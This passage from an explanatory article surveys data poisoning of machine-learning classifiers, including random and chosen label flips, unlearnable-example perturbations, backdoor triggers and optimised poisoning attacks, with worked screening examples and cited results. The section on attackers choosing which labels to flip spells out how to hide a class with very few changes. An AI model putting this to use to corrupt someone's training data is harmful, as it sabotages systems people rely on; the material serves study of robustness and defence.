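A random forest reduces the problem by training many trees, each on a random sample of the examples and with a random choice of features at each question, and combining their predictions by vote. A false label that changes the prediction of a small leaf in one tree may be missing from the next tree's sample, or end up in a larger leaf there. If three trees each misclassified a case 10% of the time, independently of each other, their majority vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Real trees share most of their training data, so the benefit is smaller. It can disappear if the attacker flips many labels among similar cases, because most of the trees then learn the same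 mistake.

Combining the votes of many decision trees doesn't always protect a classifier against random label flips. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) sorted malware into seven families and found the random forest the least robust of their models. Its accuracy fell almost in a straight line as they flipped more labels, while an SVM and a simple neural network held up well. One possible reason is that forests often grow their trees until the leaves contain very few examples, and the proofs of robustness to random flips don't apply to leaves that small.

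### Neural networks learn the pattern first and the exceptions later

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights. It usually has enough weights to fit every label in its training set, including the false ones, though doing so typically takes a while. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed a small network as it learned handwritten digits from a training set in which 20% of the labels were wrong.

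| Stage of training | What the network did with mislabelled images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Around epoch 5 | gave the true digit for 96.3% of them | peaked at 97.3% |
| Epoch 200 | gave the false label for 97.9% of them | 85.5% |

Early in training, the network predicted the true class of nearly all the mislabelled images. It began to memorise the false labels around epoch 11, and its test accuracy fell as it did so.

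*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a simplified network fits the true labels before the false ones. In the paper's model, every example contains a signal shared by its whole class and some noise unique to that example. The true labels outnumber the false ones, so their combined effect on the network's weights teaches it the signal first. The network's estimates for the correctly labelled examples are then close to their labels, so these examples barely change the weights any further. The mislabelled examples now affect the weights almost as much as they can, because the network confidently predicts a different class from the one on their label. The network can only fit them by using their unique noise, which then causes errors on new cases.

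Han and colleagues saw the same two stages in a larger network trained on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. Its predictions relied at first on features such as wings and the outlines of cars, and later on specks in the background. They acknowledge that the theory covers only random flips.

A classifier tolerates random label flips better than consistent ones. In the digit experiments, test accuracy still peaked at 86.3% when 80% of the labels were wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes had spread the false labels evenly over the nine wrong digits, so each wrong digit had about 9% of a class's labels and the true digit had 20%. An attacker can instead give all the false labels in a class the same wrong value. When the researchers relabelled 40% of every class as the next class in order, the network gave that wrong answer for about 19% of the images after a single epoch,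 regardless of which images had the false labels. The network learns consistent false labels as it learns any other pattern, so stopping the training early may protect less against them.

Networks commonly learn the general patterns in their data before they fit the wrong labels, but this order depends on how they are trained and can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They updated the weights using the whole training set at once instead of the usual small batches, and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the right ones. A network trained in the same way on handwritten digits did this too. According to Liu and Lu, the likely reason is that each wrong label produces a larger training signal than each right one.

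Memorising false labels doesn't necessarily erase the true rule. In one experiment, a network trained on modular addition with 80% of the labels wrong answered new sums poorly, but its weights contained a regular wave pattern that encoded correct addition. The researchers recovered nearly perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron. That worked because mathematicians already know what the solution to modular addition looks like. A more general method, which separated the network's neurons into two groups, recovered less of the accuracy.

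### Correct labels with a false cue

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can add a faint pattern to the images of each class that is easier for the network to learn than the shape of a cat or a ship. The network learns to predict the label from the pattern, so the gap y − p between the label and its estimate shrinks almost to zero. Because that gap drives the training updates, the network then learns little more about the shapes of cats and ships. It classifies clean images poorly because they lack the pattern.

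Researchers call such images unlearnable examples, and most present them as protection for artists and photographers who don't want companies to train on their work. The mathematics is the same two-level problem as before, with the changes to the images in place of the inserted examples:

choose δ₁, …, δₙ to maximise the loss on clean test images

where the model minimises its loss on the images xᵢ + δᵢ with their true labels yᵢ

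Each δᵢ is the change to one image, commonly limited to 8 steps of brightness per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, avoided most of the computation by designing patterns that a simple linear classifier could read. They altered CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in about 40 seconds. ResNet-18, a common image network, scored 92.11% on clean test images after training on the original photographs and 12.77% after training on the altered ones. Guessing would score 10%. When they added the patterns at random to clean test images, the network's answer matched the pattern 96.36% of the time, whatever the picture showed.

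The attack works poorly if some of the training images are clean. With half of the images altered, accuracy was still 89.73%, compared with 87.69% for a network trained on clean images alone. The false cue doesn't help the network classify the clean images, so it still learns the real features from them. Altered images of this kind mostly reduce the number of useful examples, whereas flipped labels train the network on wrong answers. The attack can still work on a class if the attacker alters all of its images. When Liu and colleagues did this to one class, accuracy fell mainly on that class and stayed largely stable on the others.

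The same trick works outside photography. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to make data unlearnable, lists versions for text, audio and three-dimensional shapes.

Poisoning is less effective on networks that have already learned from other data, because the real features are easier for them to learn. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images altered by six existing methods. Training on unaltered images gave 84% accuracy on clean test images. One method lowered this only to 83%, but the other five lowered it by roughly 10 to 61 points.

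Li and colleagues then designed patterns to overcome this. They simulated a pretrained network learning the true labels, and adjusted the patterns until adding one to a picture of another class made the network misclassify it. These patterns reduced the same pretrained network's accuracy to 14.4%. Pretraining therefore offers some protection, but little against attackers who plan for it.

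## Why precision and recall move in opposite directions

The dictionary attack made SpamBayes catch more spam and block more real mail, so recall rose while precision fell. False labels can also raise recall and lower precision in other classifiers, or do the reverse. When labels are flipped at random within each class, a short formula gives the direction and size of the change from just two flip rates, ρ₊ for positives relabelled negative and ρ₋ for negatives relabelled positive.

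### Flipped labels act like a different threshold

Take a group of cases that look alike to the model, and let η be the true probability that one of them is positive. After the attack, a case in this group can have a positive label for two reasons. Either it is a true positive that kept its label, which has probability (1 − ρ₊)η, or it is a true negative that the attacker relabelled, which has probability ρ₋(1 − η). The model learns the share of positive labels in the group, so its estimate becomes

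learned probability = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋

A true probability of 0 becomes ρ₋, a true probability of 1 becomes 1 − ρ₊, and all other probabilities fall between these values in their original order. This assumes that ρ₋ and ρ₊ add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, every case gets the same estimate, because the labels carry no information about the true class.

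The classifier flags a case when the learned probability is above 0.5. Solving for η shows which cases those are:

η > (0.5 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The right-hand side is the effective threshold. A poisoned classifier with its threshold at 0.5 makes the same decisions as one trained on clean data with its threshold at this value. The effective threshold is above 0.5 if ρ₊ is the larger rate and below 0.5 if ρ₋ is. An operator who knew both flip rates could cancel the shift by adjusting the poisoned classifier's threshold.

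Raising the threshold removes the cases least likely to be positive from the flagged set, so precision rises. Some of the removed cases are true positives, so recall falls. Lowering the threshold does the opposite. Hiding positives in the training data therefore makes a classifier flag fewer cases, with higher precision and lower recall, and mislabelling negatives as positive has the opposite effect.

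### Three attacks on the screening example

Suppose an attacker relabels 30% of the positives in the screening example as negative. This takes 300 flips and multiplies the estimate for every group by 0.7. A second attacker relabels 30% of the negatives as positive, and a third flips 30% of the labels in each class.

| Group | True share positive | Learned, ρ₊ = 0.3 | Learned, ρ₋ = 0.3 | Learned, both 0.3 |
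|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63% | 93% | 66% |
| B | 60% | 42% | 72% | 54% |
| C | 40% | 28% | 58% | 46% |
| D | 0.7% | 0.5% | 30.5% | 30.3% |

On clean test cases with the same make-up, the classifiers perform as follows.

| Training labels | Effective threshold | Groups flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | A, B | 78% | 78% | 78.0% | 95.6% | 12.2% |
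| 30% of positives flipped | 0.714 | A | 90% | 54% | 67.5% | 94.8% | 23.3% |
| 30% of negatives flipped | 0.286 | A, B, C | 67% | 94% | 78.3% | 94.8% | 5.6% |
| 30% of both flipped | 0.5 | A, B | 78% | 78% | 78.0% | 95.6% | 12.2% |

Flipping 30% of the positives raises the classifier's misses from 220 to 460 and reduces its false alarms from 220 to 60. Staff who see only the flagged cases would notice that a larger share of them are real. Flipping 30% of the negatives has the opposite effect, with 60 misses and 460 false alarms.

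Accuracy is the same in both cases because the classifier makes 80 more mistakes either way. Dropping group B loses 240 true positives and avoids 160 false alarms. Including group C gains 160 true positives and adds 240 false alarms.

Flipping negatives improves F1 slightly and balanced error a lot because the classifier trained on clean data was not optimized for either measure. Its threshold is set to keep total mistakes low, while balanced error counts a missed positive nine times as heavily as a false alarm, which makes group C worth flagging. Whether the extra alarms are worth it in practice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

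Flipping 30% of the labels in each class changes 3,000 labels, ten times as many as flipping 30% of the positives alone. It doesn't change any decisions, because the effective threshold stays at 0.5 whenever the two classes have equal flip rates.

The effective threshold depends on the flip rate in each class, not on the number of flips. Suppose the attacker flips 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, which is 300 positives and 900 negatives. The effective threshold is then 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667, so the classifier flags only group A, even though three quarters of the false labels are positive, which might suggest more false alarms.

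Higher precision with lower recall isn't proof of poisoning either, because it also occurs in models trained on correct labels. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) reports that as one class became rarer, most models predicted it less often, so their precision on that class rose while their recall fell sharply.

### Tuning the threshold on the same labels

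Some operators choose a threshold other than 0.5 to keep the worse kind of error below a limit, and check it against labelled data. If some of those labels are flipped too, the threshold will be too high or too low.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be read as screening for a disease. Each person has a single score, which averages 0 among the sick and 2 among the healthy, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The operator flags everyone below a cut-off and wants to miss at most 5% of the sick. In the training data, 15% of the people labelled sick are in fact healthy.

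| Labels used to choose the cut-off | Cut-off | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| Flipped labels | 2.52 | 0.6% | 70% |

These percentages follow from the two bell curves. The healthy people falsely labelled as sick tend to have high scores, so they look like patients the test is missing. The operator raises the cut-off to catch them and flags most of the healthy population as a result. The test stays well within the limit on missed patients, but its precision falls sharply.

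According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), research on false labels has largely aimed to improve overall accuracy and has not dealt with settings where one type of error needs stricter control.

### Why a rare class is cheaper to hide

Group B drops out of the flagged set when its learned probability falls below 0.5. With ρ₋ = 0, that probability is 0.6 × (1 − ρ₊), so Group B drops out when ρ₊ exceeds one sixth. Group C joins the flagged set when its learned probability rises above 0.5. With ρ₊ = 0, that probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × ρ₋, so Group C joins when ρ₋ exceeds one sixth.

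Poisoning one sixth of the positives means flipping 167 labels, and poisoning one sixth of the negatives means flipping 1,500. An attacker who wants the classifier to miss cases therefore needs to poison 1.7% of the training set, while one who wants false alarms needs to poison 15%.

The difference comes from where random flips land. Group B contains 240 of the 1,000 positives, so about 40 of the 167 flips land there, just enough to lower its positive labels from 240 to 200 out of 400. Raising group C's positive labels from 160 to 200 also takes about 40 flips, but C contains only 240 of the 9,000 negatives, so it takes 1,500 random flips to put about 40 there. About 1,423 of the 1,500 land in group D, where they raise the learned probability from 0.7% to about 17% without changing any decisions.

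Larger flip rates eventually make the classifier useless. Once ρ₊ passes four ninths (445 flips), it stops flagging group A too, so it flags nothing. Recall is then zero, although accuracy is still 90%. Once ρ₋ passes about 49.6% (4,469 flips), the classifier flags all 10,000 cases, and both precision and accuracy are 10%.

### Ranking and balanced error survive random flips

The learned probability goes up whenever η goes up, so flips that are random within each class don't change the order of the cases. Group A stays above B, B above C and C above D in all three attacks on the screening example. AUC depends only on this order, so it stays at 0.957.

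Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that developers can safely optimise balanced error and AUC on labels like these. The rule with the lowest balanced error on the flipped labels also has the lowest balanced error on the true labels, and developers can find it without knowing the flip rates. The same is true of the ranking with the highest AUC.

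For example, here is how three possible rules score after an attacker has relabelled 30% of the positives.

| Groups the rule flags | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Balanced error, true labels | Balanced error, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.8% | 94.6% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| A and B | 95.6% | 93.9% | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| A, B and C | 94.8% | 92.2% | 5.6% | 7.0% |

A developer who chooses by accuracy on the flipped labels will flag only group A, although flagging A and B is more accurate on the true labels. Choosing by balanced error on the flipped labels leads the developer to flag A, B and C, which is also the best choice by balanced error on the true labels.

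The proof is short. Let α be the share of positive labels that are false, and β the share of negative labels that are false. (These are different from the flip rates. When the attacker flips 30% of the negatives, 2,700 of the 3,700 positive labels are false, so α is 73%.) Write FPR and FNR for a rule's true false positive rate and false negative rate. Among cases labelled negative, a share 1 − β are true negatives, and the rule flags a share FPR of those. The other β are hidden positives, and the rule flags 1 − FNR of those. The same reasoning applies to the cases labelled positive, so

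measured FPR = (1 − β) × FPR + β × (1 − FNR)

measured FNR = (1 − α) × FNR + α × (1 − FPR)

Averaging the two lines gives

measured balanced error = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β) / 2

The same linear formula applies to every rule's balanced error, so the best rule stays the best. AUC follows the same formula because it can be written in terms of the average balanced error over a range of thresholds.

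This works because the two error rates have equal weight. If a measure instead gives them weights u and v, then on the flipped labels the true FPR has weight u(1 − β) − vα and the true FNR has weight v(1 − α) − uβ. The ratio between the weights stays the same for all α and β only if u = v.

The rule with the lowest balanced error flags every case whose probability is above the base rate. Flips change the base rate by the same formula as any other probability. In the screening example, it goes from 10% to 7% when ρ₊ = 0.3, and to 37% when ρ₋ = 0.3. Groups A, B and C stay above it each time, and D stays below. The developer can calculate the new base rate from the data, since it is the share of positive labels. Menon and colleagues proved that no other measure with a single best threshold has this property for every possible α and β.

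Other measures can still rank rules correctly under particular kinds of flips. Accuracy does so when the two flip rates are equal, as the screening example showed. The product of precision and recall does so when the attacker flips only positives. In that case, measured recall doesn't change on average, because the positives that keep their labels are a random sample, and measured precision shrinks by the same factor for every rule.

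An attack can still raise a classifier's balanced error. Flipping 30% of the positives raised it from 12.2% to 23.3% when the threshold was 0.5. The developer benefits from the result only by aiming for low balanced error from the start and setting the threshold at the share of positive labels.

Menon and colleagues did this with a small neural network on several public datasets, flipping labels in the training data and testing on clean cases. These are their results, averaged over 100 runs, for a collection of emails and a larger set of handwritten digits.

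| ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Balanced error, email | AUC, email | Balanced error, digits | AUC, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9% | 0.975 | 3.6% | 0.991 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.7% | 0.970 | 3.6% | 0.990 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 10.5% | 0.951 | 4.1% | 0.988 |

Random flips affect these measures predictably enough to help test estimates of them. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, study ways to estimate the best balanced error or AUC that any model could reach on a dataset. The true best value is unknown for real data, so they add random false labels, calculate how far the best value must move, and check whether the estimates stay within the resulting bounds.

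### Small samples and simple models

The formula for the learned probability, like the proofs for decision trees, assumes many cases. With 30% of both classes flipped, group B should end up with 216 positive labels out of 400, only 16 more than half. If each label flips independently, there is about a 5% chance that B has 200 or fewer and drops out of the flagged set. In a training set a tenth of the size, B has 40 cases and the chance rises to about 35%.

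More data makes up for this, but it can take a lot. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a standard bound on how many examples are enough to guarantee a certain accuracy when both classes have the same flip rate ρ. That number is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ρ)², so it is about three times the number for clean labels at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times at 40%.

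The model also has to be flexible enough to fit the new probabilities. If an attacker flips 30% of the negatives, no group's learned probability of a positive label should be below 30%. Logistic regression can't represent this, because its estimates approach 0 as the score falls. A clear negative with a false label therefore keeps a strong influence on the weights, which can change how much each feature counts and how the model ranks the cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites a proof by Long and Servedio that even equal random flips can reduce some linear classifiers to random guessing.

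Changing the loss function helps. The straight-line formula applies to a count of mistakes, but real training algorithms minimise a smoother loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) showed that the formula still holds if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the losses for a score z and for −z always add up to the same constant. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because its two values add up to 1.4 at a score of 0 and 5.0 at a score of 5. This leaves extra terms in the formula that differ from rule to rule, so training can settle on a different rule.

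In one set of experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better than many common losses when labels were wrong. But a model trained with symmetric losses doesn't give estimated probabilities, so an operator can't use it to pick out doubtful cases for review.

### When some cases are more likely to be mislabelled

So far, the chance of a label being flipped has depended only on the example's true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) criticizes this assumption because, in practice, the chance often depends on the individual example's properties too.

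The formula for the learned probability still works if each group has its own ρ₊ and ρ₋. But each group then has its own effective threshold, so there may be no single threshold that describes the whole classifier.

In their 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues studied label flips whose rate depends on the case but not on its class, so positives and negatives in the same group have the same flip rate. They proved that if this rate is below 50% everywhere, a threshold of 0.5 gives the same classifications as it would with clean labels, because each group's learned probability moves towards 0.5 but never crosses it. No other threshold has this guarantee, so balanced error is no longer safe to optimise. This is nearly the reverse of the 2015 result, in which balanced error was safe to optimise and accuracy was not.

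Suppose a careless contractor labelled group D of the screening example and got 45% of the labels wrong in both classes, while the other groups' labels are correct. The learned probability for D rises from 0.7% to 45%. This is still below 50%, so the classifier still flags A and B and its accuracy remains 95.6%. However, D now ranks above C, and AUC falls from 0.957 to 0.807. A developer who sets the threshold at the share of positive labels, now 48%, will no longer flag C. The balanced error of that rule is 12.2%, compared with 5.6% if all the labels were correct.

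Honest mistakes on hard cases do less harm to the ranking. Menon and colleagues proved that the order of the cases survives if flips are most common where η is close to 0.5 and become rarer towards 0 and 1. The proof also requires that ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1 for every case and that ρ₊ − ρ₋ does not increase as η increases. The contractor's mistakes break the main condition because D contains the easiest cases.

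They tested flips of this kind on images of the digits 6 and 7, after removing the images closest to the boundary between the two. With 16% of the training labels flipped, a simple linear model still classified 98.7% of clean test images correctly. With 39% flipped, its accuracy fell to 82.6%, while a method called Isotron, which learns both the weights and the curve that turns scores into probabilities, reached 87.7%. These are good results for so many false labels, but the digits were easy to tell apart.

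Recent methods for case-dependent flips need extra assumptions or information. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ to be below 1 for each kind of case, not just on average, so that labels remain informative everywhere. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) deals with data in which only some positives are labelled, and some are more likely to be labelled than others. The method estimates each case's chance of being labelled and corrects the AUC for it. It often worked well even when the researchers added random errors to those estimates, though performance tended to fall as the errors grew.

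### An attacker who chooses the cases

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip, rather than flipping them at random, needs to relabel only 41 of group B's 240 positives to hide the group. This leaves 199 positive labels out of 400, just under half, so the classifier stops flagging the group. Precision is then 90% and recall 54%, the same as after 300 random flips, but the attacker has poisoned only 0.41% of the training set.

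Applying the formula to the class as a whole does not reveal this. Flipping 41 of the 1,000 positives makes ρ₊ 4.1%, which raises the effective threshold to only 0.521. Group B, at 60%, is above that threshold and so appears safe.

An attacker who can choose which cases to relabel can cause a false alarm with as few flips as a miss, because relabelling 41 negatives in group C is enough to get it flagged. Hiding a rare class takes fewer flips than causing a false alarm only when the flips are random. The attacker can also change the ranking by relabelling 81 positives in group B, which leaves it with 159 positive labels and puts it below group C, which has 160.

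Diochnos treats this freedom to choose as one of the main differences between poisoning and noise. In one of his examples, the features determine the true class completely, so every group is purely positive or purely negative. The attacker picks groups that make up a share ε of the data and flips slightly more than half the labels in each, so the learner gets all of those groups wrong. With enough data, the attacker can cause an error rate of at least ε by poisoning just over ε/2 of the training set.

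He contrasts this with an adversary who can change any of the labels in a random selection. A learner with enough data can tolerate this adversary at any rate below 50%, because correct labels remain the majority in every group. But this guarantee also assumes that the features determine the class. In the screening example they don't, and an adversary with access to a random 30% of the labels could flip only the positives among them, which is the attack with ρ₊ = 0.3. The classifier then stops labelling group B as positive.

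## How much poisoned data it takes

In the screening example, an attacker could hide group B with 167 random flips among the positives or with 41 chosen ones. Experiments on real classifiers also show a gap between random and chosen poison, and it is often much wider. The damage also depends on the model, the data set and the individual case under attack, so there is no single poisoning rate at which classifiers fail.

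### Random flips at 5%, 10% and 20%

Khan and Abusager compared three classifiers at three poisoning rates. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They poisoned the data by giving randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost on clean test images.

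| Images | Classifier | Clean accuracy | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Clothing | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

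The two linear models lost the most, and the early flips did more damage than the later ones. On clothing, the first 400 flips lowered the SVM's score by 5.2 points, and quadrupling the number of flips lowered it by less than one more point. The random forest hardly changed, probably because its trees outvoted the scattered false labels.

The forest's losses amount to 4 to 15 of the 2,000 test images. Khan and Abusager used a single random seed, so differences that small could be luck. The forest appears to do better on clothing with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%, which is very unlikely to be a real effect. Khan and Abusager also trained on only 8,000 images per collection, and the same flip rates might do less harm in a larger training set.

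Their backdoors had an attack success rate between 97% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, image set and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of its starting level in every combination except the SVM on clothing at 20%, which lost 3.3 points. The random forest, which resisted flipped labels best, also learned the trigger best, and on digits it classified every stamped image as a zero at all three rates. Because even the lowest rate, 5%, was enough in every combination, these results don't show how little poison a backdoor needs.

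### Enough correct labels can outweigh random ones

Neural networks can tolerate far more random mislabelling than this if they also get enough correct labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all their correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. With 100 added, about 11 labels in every 101 were right, ten of them by chance. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly, while a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, fell to about 40%. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, a deep network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

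The network could still learn because the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits. The true digit had 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit had 9.9%, so the true one was still the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that, with unlimited data, certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below

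(K − 1) / K

where K is the number of classes and the wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. In Rolnick and colleagues' most extreme test, about 89% of the labels were wrong.

A lead of one percentage point is detectable only in a large dataset. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues also found that losing correct labels did more harm than adding random ones. Each of Khan and Abusager's flips removed a correct label and added a wrong one, so the two experiments can't be compared by poisoning rate alone.

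When Rolnick and colleagues made the random labels favour certain wrong classes, the network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. An attacker who gives every mislabelled example in a class the same wrong label reaches that point by relabelling half the class instead of nine tenths of it.

### Optimised poison at the same rate

An attacker who designs the poisoned examples can do much more damage with the same number of them. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) compared flipping labels with altering images and leaving their labels unchanged. A second neural network altered the images to do as much harm as possible, adjusting them while a simulated victim trained on them. The same researchers published a stronger attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning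 Attacks* (2023). It first damages a trained model's weights directly, then searches for training images that would lead ordinary training to those damaged weights.

This table shows the points of accuracy lost with about three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | 2023 attack | 2023 attack, normal pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
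| Digits, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 |
| Digits, simple neural network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 | not given |

Flipped labels had almost no effect on the neural networks. The convolutional network misclassified only one more digit out of 10,000. The flips followed a fixed rule (a digit y became 10 − y), so they were neither random nor chosen to do the most harm. The optimised images damaged every model, and the 2023 attack did the most damage to the linear one.

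About half of the 2023 attack's effect on logistic regression came from pixel values that no clean image has. When the researchers restricted the poison to the normal range, the loss fell from 23 points to 11. An operator can easily check for impossible values, so the last column better indicates what an attacker could do without being caught.

Both attacks also assume that the attacker knows the model's design and has the clean training data. They take a lot of computation. The 2022 attack on ResNet-18 ran for 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Flipping labels at random takes neither knowledge nor computing time, so it is a more likely attack even though it does less harm.

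### The least poison that can produce a chosen model

The 2023 paper also gives a minimum amount of poison for reaching a particular set of bad weights, w. Training can settle at w only if the pulls of all the examples cancel out there. If the clean examples pull the weights inward, towards zero, the poisoned ones have to pull outward. In logistic regression, an example whose label agrees with the model pulls outward with a strength of

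t / (1 + e^t)

where t is the size of the example's score. The factor 1 / (1 + e^t) is the gap between the label and the estimate. Making the example more extreme increases t but shrinks the gap, so the product never exceeds 0.28. The attacker therefore needs at least

(average inward pull of the clean examples) / 0.28

poisoned examples for each clean one. If the average inward pull is 0.1, that means at least 36 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

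The midpoint classifier had no such limit, so an attacker could move its boundary as far as they liked by making five examples more extreme. But the limit here applies only to weights that the clean examples pull inward. If the clean examples pull a weight outward, the attacker can use examples whose labels contradict the model, and the pull of those examples has no upper limit.

Lu and colleagues tested the calculated minimum on a simple two-dimensional problem, using an attack meant to produce models that misclassified every test case. The attack succeeded only when the amount of poison was above that minimum. On the digits, exactly reproducing a damaged logistic regression model that had lost 71 points of accuracy would take at least 115 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. But ten per 100 were enough to lower the classifier's accuracy by 64 points. An attacker who just wants to ruin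 a classifier doesn't need to reach an exact set of weights, so the formula is a poor guide to how much poison is safe.

### Why some data sets resist

The same amount of poison can badly degrade a classifier on one data set and have little effect on another. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied linear SVMs protected by an ideal filter, which discards training examples that are too far from the true average of their class. The researchers looked for the most harmful poison that could get through the filter.

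On a collection of film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. On two image problems, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the error rate stayed at or below 4% even with 30% poisoned data. The researchers calculated approximate upper limits of 7% and 10% for any attack on these two problems.

The two digits are far apart compared with the spread within each class, so an example close enough to pass the filter can't move the boundary much. The reviews have very many features, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the averages of the two classes are close together. Poisoned reviews can therefore pass the filter and still change the weights a lot.

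No real operator knows the true averages. When the filter had to estimate them from the poisoned data, 30% poison shifted the estimates and raised the error rate on the digits to 40%. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could guarantee that both image problems were resistant. So a data set's resistance depends partly on how much poison it contains.

Data sets also differ in how many labels must be flipped to change the prediction for one chosen case. Gupta and colleagues estimated this number for linear classifiers on 15 data sets. The average ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to more than 30% for loan applications. These are upper estimates, so fewer flips might be enough.

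However, the attack was least reliable on the data sets in this study that seemed to need the smallest share of flipped labels. On the five where the average was below 5%, retraining on the flipped labels produced the attacker's intended answer only 17% to 55% of the time, compared with at least 93% of the time on the eight where it was above 12%.

### Why some cases are much easier to attack

Averages also hide large differences between individual cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, took 100 test photographs of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make a network mistake each one for each of the nine other classes. They altered 1% of the training images too slightly for people to notice and kept the labels correct. They tried each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks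 succeeded all eight times and 17% succeeded three times or fewer.

The researchers could partly predict, without running an attack, which images would be easy targets. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly throughout training. An image whose prediction keeps changing is probably close to the decision boundary, so a small shift can put it on the wrong side. Among images of planes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 least consistently classified and 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified.

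Some of the least consistent images may have been misclassified before the attack, which would inflate the 94%. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues used a pretrained network and chose only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. One attack still succeeded on 95% of the least consistent images and 50% of the most consistent, which largely rules out earlier misclassification as the whole explanation.

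This history was a better guide to misclassification than the final network's confidence. In one comparison, a group of planes with an average confidence of 99.99% was misclassified as birds in 91% of attempts. Another group, with an average confidence of 99.85% but a more consistent history, was misclassified in 47%.

Adding more poison did not eliminate the difference between the two groups of images. For the ten most consistent images, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. The ten least consistent images reached a 70% success rate with 0.1% poison, while the most consistent needed 1.5%, or about 15 times as much. Ten images per group is a small sample, but the difference is very large.

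The misclassification rate also depends on which wrong class the attacker aims for. Ships were misclassified 93% of the time when the target was the easiest class and 67% when it was the hardest.

The prediction method failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training images each. For one pair of classes, the least consistent images were the hardest to attack, with a success rate of 25% compared with 66% for the most consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too little data per class to give a meaningful training history. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data and the model, so an attacker without that knowledge would probably succeed less often on all of these images.

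### Does the share or the number matter?

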